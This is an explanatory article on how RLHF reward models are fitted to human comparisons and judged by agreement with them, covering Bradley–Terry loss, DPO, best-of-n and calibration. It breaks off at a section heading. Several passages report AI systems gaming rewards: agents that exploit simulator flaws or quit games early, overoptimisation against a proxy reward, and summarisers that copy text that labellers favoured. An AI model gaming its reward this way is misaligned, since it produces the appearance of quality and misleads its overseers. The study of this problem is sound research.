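# Agreement between human feedback and a learned reward in RLHF, and what it fails to guarantee

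## Why a learned reward is judged by its agreement with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a helpful answer, a readable summary or a robot's backflip. People compare samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the system towards output that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the method has since become a standard step in building chat models.

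In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer writes a formula for the reward, a number that measures how well the system did. A video game's score often works as the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic. It also describes agents that, given a poor formula, exploited flaws in the simulator, collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, or left a game early to avoid losing points. RLHF replaces the formula with a function fitted to human judgements.

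### One prompt and two answers

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible answer bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer answer acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick practice run and a couple of points to get across, and then tells the user to rest.

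The language model under training is the *policy*. For each prompt $x$, it gives every possible response $y$ a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$. For simplicity, suppose that the only possible responses are the blunt answer and the warm one, and that the policy starts by giving each a probability of one half. A *reward* is a function $r(x,y)$ that scores a response to a prompt. The *true reward*, $r^*$, reflects what the person actually values; suppose it is 1 for the blunt answer and 3 for the warm one. A developer can't observe these values directly, but can show someone both answers and ask which is better. The reply is a *preference comparison*.

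Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking for absolute scores rather than comparisons early on, but found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Experiments on synthetic tasks also suggested that comparisons carried almost as much information as scores.

Chat is a simple case of reinforcement learning. A robot, by contrast, acts many times in a row, and each action changes what it faces next. In the standard chat set-up, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one response, and the response gets a single score.

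### The two stages

RLHF usually begins with a model that can already hold a conversation, because its developers have trained it to imitate example answers. This model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Developers then sample responses, collect human comparisons, and train a *reward model* $\hat r$ to predict which response people chose. The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer produces one number instead of a next word. Most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If the warm answer has a true reward of 3 and the other answer has a true reward of 1, people would pick the warm answer about 88% of the time.

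After that they optimise the policy. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that fixed this recipe, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the optimisation, by Lambert's account. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

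The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's responses. The right-hand term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The *KL divergence* between them is $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat.

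*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact solution to this problem as a tilted version of the reference policy, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by $\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the reward model has correctly recovered scores of 1 for the blunt answer and 3 for the warm one. With $\beta = 1$, the warm answer's probability rises from 50% to 88%, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.33 nats. Halving $\beta$ raises the probability to 98% and the divergence to 0.60 nats, while $\beta = 4$ raises the probability to only 62%. If the reward model had the scores reversed, the solution would favour the blunt answer just as strongly, because the objective includes the learned reward $\hat r$ but no human judgement.

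Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, labellers judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the damage a faulty $\hat r$ can do but does not correct it, and notes that some recent large-scale training runs have dropped the penalty.

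*Best-of-n* is a cruder way to use a reward model and needs no further training. The developer samples $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that $\hat r$ scores highest. With $n = 2$ in the example, the warm answer is kept unless both samples are blunt, so it appears 75% of the time. Researchers usually take the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy to be $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, about 1.8 nats for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$, but this formula is strictly an upper bound. If the reference policy has two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, for any $n$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is close to the true value when $n$ is small relative to the number of possible responses, as it normally is for all but very short text.

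In 2026 developers use both learned rewards and rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or code passes its tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, name creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks as areas where developers still need learned reward models or language-model judges. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of reward in *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's September 2026 recipe for training an open base model in eight consecutive stages. The recipe begins with imitation, followed by checkable rewards for reasoning and code. RLHF comes last because a learned reward is easy to game and a late stage leaves less time for gaming it. For RLHF, they used an existing open reward model on 75,815 prompts, with a penalty on long answers, and commissioned no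 new human labels. On Arena-Hard v2, where a language model judges answers to open-ended prompts, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. They still warn that "a higher pointwise score does not always correspond to a better response".

### Why agreement became the test

Measuring how far the learned reward $\hat r$ lies from the true reward $r^*$ would test a reward model directly, but this is usually impossible because $r^*$ is unknown. In its set-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the reward that encodes human preferences as "never observed". Methods exist for comparing a learned reward with a known true one, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people mostly use reward modelling when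 they have no true reward to compare with.

Human feedback, by contrast, can be observed. If people's choices arise from $r^*$ through the assumed feedback model, then $r^*$ gives the correct probability of every choice under that model, and no other reward can predict the choices better on average. A candidate that predicts them badly is therefore not the true reward. In the example, a reward model that scored the two answers equally would predict an even split, and a few dozen comparisons would probably be enough to show that it is wrong. This is a sound reason to require agreement with feedback, but agreement can't distinguish the true reward from other candidates that predict the choices equally well.

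Agreement with human feedback is also practical to measure. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that making reward learning a separate step lets developers apply the ordinary tools of supervised learning and evaluate the reward model in isolation. They can hold back some comparisons, check the model's predictions against them, and measure agreement the same day. The obvious alternative is to train a policy on the reward and judge its outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this expensive and noisy, and the result may depend on the choice of algorithm, the policy's architecture and the compute spent. People also judge those outputs by whether they approve of them, which is the signal the reward model learned from, so the evaluation is likely to miss the same problems as the training feedback.

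Agreement has the same weakness, as Ziegler and colleagues found. They used 60,000 comparisons to train models to summarise articles, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written reference summaries. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. A reward model that captured this habit would agree well with the feedback but might not capture what makes a good summary, and the researchers warn that success with the labellers does not show that it does.

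### How the method began

Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF to two 2011 papers, one by Akrour and colleagues and one by Cheng and colleagues, which independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. Later work built on the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. The person picked the better clip, called it a tie, or declined to compare. The researchers treated the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments" and fitted a neural network to the choices while the agent trained on the network's current output. This definition already makes agreement the criterion, because it implies that a good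 reward is one that explains what people chose.

Most of their tasks had a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only for grading. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons trained the agent almost as well as the real reward did. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. The agent learned substantially on most of them but failed to get past the first level of Qbert. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The backflip had no built-in reward, so the researchers judged the result by watching. They taught it with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

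The researchers trained the reward to agree with the comparisons, but they measured success by the agent's behaviour. One of their experiments shows why they needed to. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played the same volley over and over.

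### A reward that fits and a policy that works

Whether a reward explains the feedback is a question about predictions on comparisons. Whether the policy trained on that reward is any good is a question about the responses the policy goes on to produce. The usual measure of policy quality is *regret*. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy's responses. Then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi') - J(\pi),$$

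where $\Pi$ contains the policies available under the same limits, for instance all those within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Some authors keep the KL penalty inside the comparison and measure the shortfall on the whole objective. For that version *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives a neat identity: with the true reward in the objective, the shortfall equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the trained policy to the optimal one.

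In the example with $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the warm answer 88% of the time and earns an average true reward of 2.76. A reward model with the two scores swapped leads to a policy that earns 1.24, so the regret is 1.52. That reward model also agrees badly with human feedback, since it predicts that 12% of people will choose the warm answer when 88% do. With only two answers, any reward model that correctly predicts the 88% has the right gap between the scores and therefore leads to the right policy. A real policy chooses among an enormous number of responses, and people have compared almost none of them, so a reward model can predict the available comparisons well and still lead to a bad policy.

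Measuring regret requires knowing $r^*$, so researchers run experiments in which they choose $r^*$ themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and called its score the *gold reward*. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. A smaller model's score is the *proxy reward*. As training or best-of-n raised the proxy reward, the gold reward first rose and then fell, an effect they named overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because a gold model is a neural network, its labels don't reflect the fatigue or shortcuts of a human labeller. These experiments therefore isolate the gap between a learned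 reward and its source of labels, but don't measure the gap between labels and what people care about.

Writers on RLHF may call a reward "consistent" with feedback when it agrees with the choices people made. In statistics, consistency is a stronger property, meaning that an estimate converges on the true value as the data grow. Even this does not guarantee a good policy from a finite set of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that, when rewards are linear in known features, the standard fitted reward converges but a policy trained on it can fail. In the same result, training on a deliberately pessimistic version of the estimate succeeds, provided that the comparisons cover the right responses.

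## Fitting a reward to human feedback

To fit a reward, the developer first assumes a *feedback model*, a rule for how a person's true reward produces the feedback they give. Under that rule, every candidate reward implies a probability for each piece of feedback in the data. The developer then looks for the candidate that makes the feedback most probable, in practice by minimising the *loss*, the average negative log-probability of the feedback. The rule is an assumption about people, and different rules can yield different rewards from the same feedback.

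### The loss for a pair of responses

For comparisons, the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance of winning is the competitor's share of the two strengths combined. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. In RLHF the competitors are responses, and a response's strength is the exponential of its reward:

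$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form, which depends only on the difference between the rewards. Suppose a person perceives each response's reward with some random error and picks the response whose reward seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities also follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

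Now write $y_w$ for the response a labeller chose, $y_l$ for the one they rejected, and $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ for the gap between them. The probability of that label is $\sigma(\Delta)$, so the loss over $N$ comparisons is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(\Delta_i).$$

If two responses get equal scores, the loss is 0.693 whichever one the labeler preferred. If their scores differ by 1, the predicted share of people who prefer the higher-scoring response is 73.1%. The loss is then 0.313 if the labeler preferred that response and 1.313 if they preferred the other.

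The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ with respect to the gap $\Delta$ is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, so a training step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The size of this derivative equals the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite label. When the model scores one response 1 higher than the other, the size is 0.269 if the label agrees with the model's ranking and 0.731 if it disagrees. If the model already scores the chosen response 5 higher, the size is only 0.007. Training therefore concentrates on comparisons where the model ranks the responses wrongly or scores the two responses about equally.

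### The part of the loss that no reward can remove

Suppose ten people compare the same two responses and seven prefer the first. If the model predicts that a share $p$ of people will choose the first, the seven labels push its score up with a total force of $7(1-p)$ and the other three push it down with a force of $3p$. The forces balance at $p = 0.7$, where the gap between the scores is $\ln(7/3) = 0.847$ and the average loss reaches its minimum of 0.611. A gap of 2 also puts the first response ahead, as most of the labellers did, but its loss is 0.727, worse than predicting an even split, because the loss penalises misplaced confidence as well as a wrong order.

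No reward can get below 0.611 on these labels, because the same response can't both win and lose. This is the *irreducible loss*. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected Bradley–Terry loss always splits into a constant that no reward can change and a term that measures the model's error. With each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data,

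$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the first response, $\hat p$ is the predicted share, and $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of the label. In the example, a gap of 2 has an irreducible loss of 0.611 and an avoidable loss of 0.116.

The irreducible part of the loss depends on which pairs people compared. It is 0.365 when 88% of people agree, as with the blunt and warm answers, and zero when everyone agrees. A loss of 0.61 could therefore come from a perfect reward model on close pairs or a poor one on easy pairs. The two parts of the loss are also hard to separate when each pair has only one label. A large network can then memorise individual labels and push its training loss below the irreducible level, so developers need to measure the loss on comparisons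 kept out of training.

Labels can often contradict the true reward even when the feedback model is exactly right. In a variant of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities of their gold reward, which serves as the true reward. Of those labels, 33.6% went against the gold reward's ordering.

If people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, no set of scores can remove all of the avoidable loss. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. No set of scores can produce this cycle. The best fit gives all three the same score and a loss of 0.693, although predicting 80% each time would reduce the loss to 0.500. Cycles are possible because, as Fang and colleagues point out, $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ separate preference probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model has only $n-1$ free parameters.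 For sixteen responses, that is 120 probabilities and 15 parameters.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit then converges to the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones in KL divergence. They tested this on simulated comparisons among sixteen items, with one set of labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one that violated it. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so more data improved the fit but did not make the model suitable. They suggest caution with datasets in which someone produced the preferred response by editing the rejected one, since such pairs may violate Bradley–Terry's assumptions.

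### Unanimous labels and careless ones

If all ten people choose the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. The same happens with any item that wins every comparison. Fang and colleagues cite a condition that Ford proved in 1957 for a finite best fit to exist: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other.

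Few preference datasets are likely to meet that condition, so developers add *regularisation*, a penalty on extreme values. With a penalty of 0.01 times the squared gap, an option that wins all ten of its comparisons gets a gap of about 2.8 and a predicted preference of 94%. A Bayesian prior that makes huge gaps unlikely has a similar effect. In a neural reward model, the penalty usually applies to the network's weights. Christiano and colleagues adjusted its strength to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

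They also assumed that 10% of responses were random. People sometimes press the wrong button, and the chance of that doesn't vanish when one clip is obviously better, as Bradley–Terry implies. The predicted probability becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05,$$

with $\Delta$ here the first option's lead, so it always lies between 5% and 95%. This matters most for mistakes on easy pairs. If the model puts one clip 8 ahead and a labeller picks the other, the ordinary loss is 8.0 and the label pushes with almost full force. With the allowance, the loss is 3.0 and the force is 0.006, so one slip can't distort the reward much. The allowance also changes what ordinary labels mean. Seven wins in ten now imply a gap of 0.956 instead of 0.847, because the model blames some of the three losses on carelessness.

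The same method can handle ties. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each clip, which brings the two scores closer together. They threw out pairs that the person couldn't compare.

### Rankings, ratings and demonstrations

People can give many kinds of feedback besides picking the better of two responses. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put most of them into one formula. They treat any feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, and they use a *grounding function* $\psi$ to translate each option into behaviour that a reward can score:

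$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\lambda\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ describes how reliably the person picks the best option. When it is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the best. With two options and $\lambda = 1$, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
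|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | That behaviour |
| Switching a robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Pushing a robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned motion, bent smoothly to include the push |
| An instruction in words | Everything the person could have said | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |

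Under the formula, switching off a robot gives information about the reward. The person could have done nothing, so the planned motion probably had a lower reward than stopping. However, when nobody listed the person's options, the developer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person saw both options.

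A ranking is a series of choices: the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. This is the *Plackett–Luce model*. For responses in the order $y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K$, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$,

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first is ranked top with probability 0.665 and the second beats the third with probability 0.731, so the full ranking has a probability of 0.486. Under Plackett–Luce, adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others, which can be unrealistic. If people are evenly split between a blunt answer and a warm one, and a near-copy of the warm answer is added, the two warm answers should share half the choices and the blunt answer should stay at about 50%, but Plackett–Luce lowers it to 33%.

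Developers often split rankings into pairs instead. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that shuffling all the pairs together made the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, because pairs from one ranking are closely related. As Lambert describes it, the developers fixed this by keeping each prompt's pairs in one batch and averaging their losses, which also stops prompts with more responses from dominating. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that splitting a ranking keeps the data but discards its joint structure. In the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, treating the three pairs as independent gives a 13% probability to cycles, which no ranking can contain.

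Ratings let a person say that two responses are both bad, which comparisons do not. The simplest fit minimises the squared difference between the predicted reward and the rating, which assumes that the rating equals the reward plus normally distributed noise. Another approach divides the reward scale into bands such as "bad", "okay" and "good" and trains the model to put each behaviour in the right band. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that the existing loss of this kind pulls every behaviour towards the middle of its band, even when some "good" behaviours are much better than others. They instead take one behaviour from each band, rank them by predicted reward, and penalise the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is 2/3. They prove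 that, if the ratings contain no errors, the true reward always minimises their loss but may not minimise the older one. However, their loss uses only the order of the ratings, so it discards some of the absolute information that makes ratings useful.

It's not settled whether people find it easier to rate outputs or compare them. Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers struggled to give text fine-grained scores, while Kharyal and colleagues cite a study in which people rating robot behaviour reported less mental effort than people comparing it.

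Demonstrations are harder to fit because each one counts as a choice among all possible behaviours. The sum in the denominator then covers too many behaviours to list, so developers have to approximate it. One shortcut is to treat each demonstration as the winner of a comparison against random behaviour.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used that shortcut to compare six kinds of feedback across ten simulated robotics and driving tasks. They generated all the feedback by computer, usually 10,000 items of each kind, trained a reward model on each kind, and trained policies on the reward models. Ratings, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of "descriptive" feedback matched or beat comparisons on various tasks. Descriptive feedback generally did best, except on a swimming task, where demonstrations did. On some tasks, including the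 swimming one, policies trained on the learned rewards did much worse than policies trained on the true reward.

The strong result for descriptive feedback calls for some caution because Metz and colleagues generated the descriptions by grouping similar moments of behaviour and labelling each group with its average true reward. They acknowledge that similar feedback would be difficult to collect from people. The more useful finding is that comparisons have no general advantage when the feedback is accurate. As the researchers added errors, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons diverged more from the true reward than those learned from descriptions. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single kind of feedback on one running task but did no better than the average kind on a walking task.

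### Judging behaviour by its reward or by its regret

Each clip in Christiano and colleagues' experiments contained many actions, so the researchers added up the rewards within each clip and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most work on preferences between clips still assumes that the preferences depend on these totals, which is known as the *partial return* model.

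*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) argues that people also care about where a clip begins and ends. It describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but hasn't yet, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward and the imminent crash hasn't lowered it yet, so the partial return model predicts a preference for the first clip, though most people would probably prefer the second.

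Their alternative uses regret, applied here to a clip and not to a whole policy. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that anyone could collect from state $s$ onwards. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\tau$ that runs from $s_0$ to $s_{\text{end}}$ is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t \in \tau} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

and the probability of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is $\sigma(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1))$. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both earn −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away leave the robot seven steps out and have a regret of 4. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

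Knox and colleagues tested the partial-return and regret models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who watched clips of a delivery van crossing a grid. The participants had first learned the true reward, expressed in dollars, so the researchers could use it in both models, adjusting only its scale. On held-out preferences, the loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This difference therefore comes from the feedback model alone. When the researchers fitted rewards to batches of roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model usually performed slightly better. The models also differ in whether unlimited preferences would determine the best policy.

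The regret model makes a stronger assumption about people, which is that they can recognise the best course of action. *SP3O* objects that this requires them to understand how the environment works. Participants in the van study had some experience of the environment, because they had driven the van before judging any clips. Fitting the model also takes more computation, because the developer must estimate $V^*$ for each candidate reward. *SP3O* proposes an intermediate model that takes account of future reward but makes fewer assumptions about the person.

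For single-turn chat, the choice between the two models makes no difference. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that they are equivalent when both clips start in the same state, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet all three conditions. The choice matters for robots, and for agents whose developers collect feedback on part of a task.

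### Applying the loss directly to the policy

So far the loss has acted on a reward model, and a separate stage has trained the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, combine the two. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the reference policy tilted towards high rewards. Taking logarithms of that solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that rescales the tilted probabilities to sum to one:

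$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. However, it's the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. The pairwise loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

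This is the Bradley–Terry loss from the start of the section, with the reward gap written in terms of how much the policy has raised or lowered each response's probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form of the reward can represent every set of preferences that Bradley–Terry can. Training needs no separate reward model or fresh samples from the policy. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

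In the worked example, with two equally likely answers and $\beta = 1$, the policy learns to give the answer that wins seven comparisons in ten 70% of the time, and the loss is again 0.611. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy must be much more extreme to reach the same agreement. To represent a reward gap of 2, it must give the losing answer 12% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but only about twice in a billion at $\beta = 0.1$.

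Unanimous labels also affect the policy more directly. In two-stage RLHF, ten wins in ten produce the regularised gap of 2.8, and at $\beta = 1$ the resulting policy still gives the losing answer 6% of the time. Under DPO without extra regularisation, the loss keeps falling until the losing answer's probability reaches zero, for any $\beta$. The DPO loss includes only the responses that people compared, so other responses affect it only through the network's shared weights and the requirement that probabilities sum to one.

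## Measuring agreement with feedback

Developers can use several measures to summarize a reward model's results on held-out comparisons, and the same model can do well on one and poorly on another.

### Accuracy, loss and the Brier score

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat r(x_i,y_{w,i}) > \hat r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big].$$

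Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap between the scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10.

The *held-out loss* is the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section, averaged over the test pairs. It depends on the gaps as well as the order. So does the *Brier score*, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

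$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability that the labeller picks the first response, and $o_i$ is 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't. Both measures are lowest, on average, when the predicted probability equals the true one. They differ on confident mistakes. A wrong prediction with a gap of 10 adds 10 to the total loss, but no pair can add more than 1 to the Brier total, so a few careless labels distort it less.

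Suppose two reward models each order seven of ten pairs correctly. The two scores in a pair always differ by 0.1 under model A and by 5 under model B. The last column shows a third model with the same ordering, whose score gaps match its 70% success rate.

| | Model A (gaps of 0.1) | Model B (gaps of 5) | Gaps of 0.847 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability for the higher-scoring response | 52.5% | 99.3% | 70% |
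| Pairwise accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Held-out loss | 0.674 | 1.507 | 0.611 |
| Brier score | 0.241 | 0.296 | 0.210 |
| Expected calibration error (defined below) | 0.175 | 0.293 | 0 |

Model B orders most pairs correctly, but its loss and Brier score are both worse than the 0.693 and 0.25 it would get by giving each option in every pair a probability of 0.5. Nearly all of its loss comes from its three mistakes, which have a loss of about 5 each.

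A developer can repair both models by multiplying each model's scores by a constant, 8.5 for model A and 0.17 for model B, and can estimate each constant from held-out comparisons. A bad loss is therefore often easy to fix when accuracy is good. Poor accuracy is harder to fix because no positive multiplier changes it. The scale of the scores also affects policy training, because multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect on the RLHF objective as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

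Accuracy also depends on how the tester counts ties, which are common when a model gives coarse ratings. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score videos, counts a tie as a wrong answer. VisionReward, one of its nine models, ties on 21% of pairs and ranks seventh under that rule, but it ranks second if the tied pairs are left out.

### Calibration

A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the pairs where it predicts a 70% chance for the first response, people should choose the first response about 70% of the time. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with what happened:

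$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|f_b - \bar p_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average and $f_b$ is the share that came true. All of model A's predictions for the higher-scoring response fall in one bin, with an average of 0.525 and a success rate of 0.70, so its ECE is 0.175.

The order of the responses can distort the measured ECE. If the chosen response always comes first, every outcome is 1, and even the perfectly calibrated model in the last column appears to have an ECE of 0.42. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses data in which the preferred item is always second, and notes that its calibration plots therefore cover only half of the probability range. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids the problem by entering every pair twice, once in each order.

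A low ECE does not make a reward model useful. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of zero on such data, but it can't tell good responses from bad ones. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a model predicts 70% for every favoured response, when the true figure is 90% on factual questions and 50% on questions of style. Its ECE is again zero, but its loss is 0.611, while a model that predicted the true figures would have a loss of 0.509. Testers can catch this by computing the ECE separately for each kind of prompt.

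Accuracy and calibration often improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both for three 32-billion-parameter models on the RewardBench benchmark, described below. Across the three models, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.0% to 90.9%, while the ECE fell from 26.7% to 10.6% to 5.2%. These ECE figures are for rating single responses as bad, normal or good, so they aren't directly comparable with the pairwise figures above.

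### Ordering more than two responses

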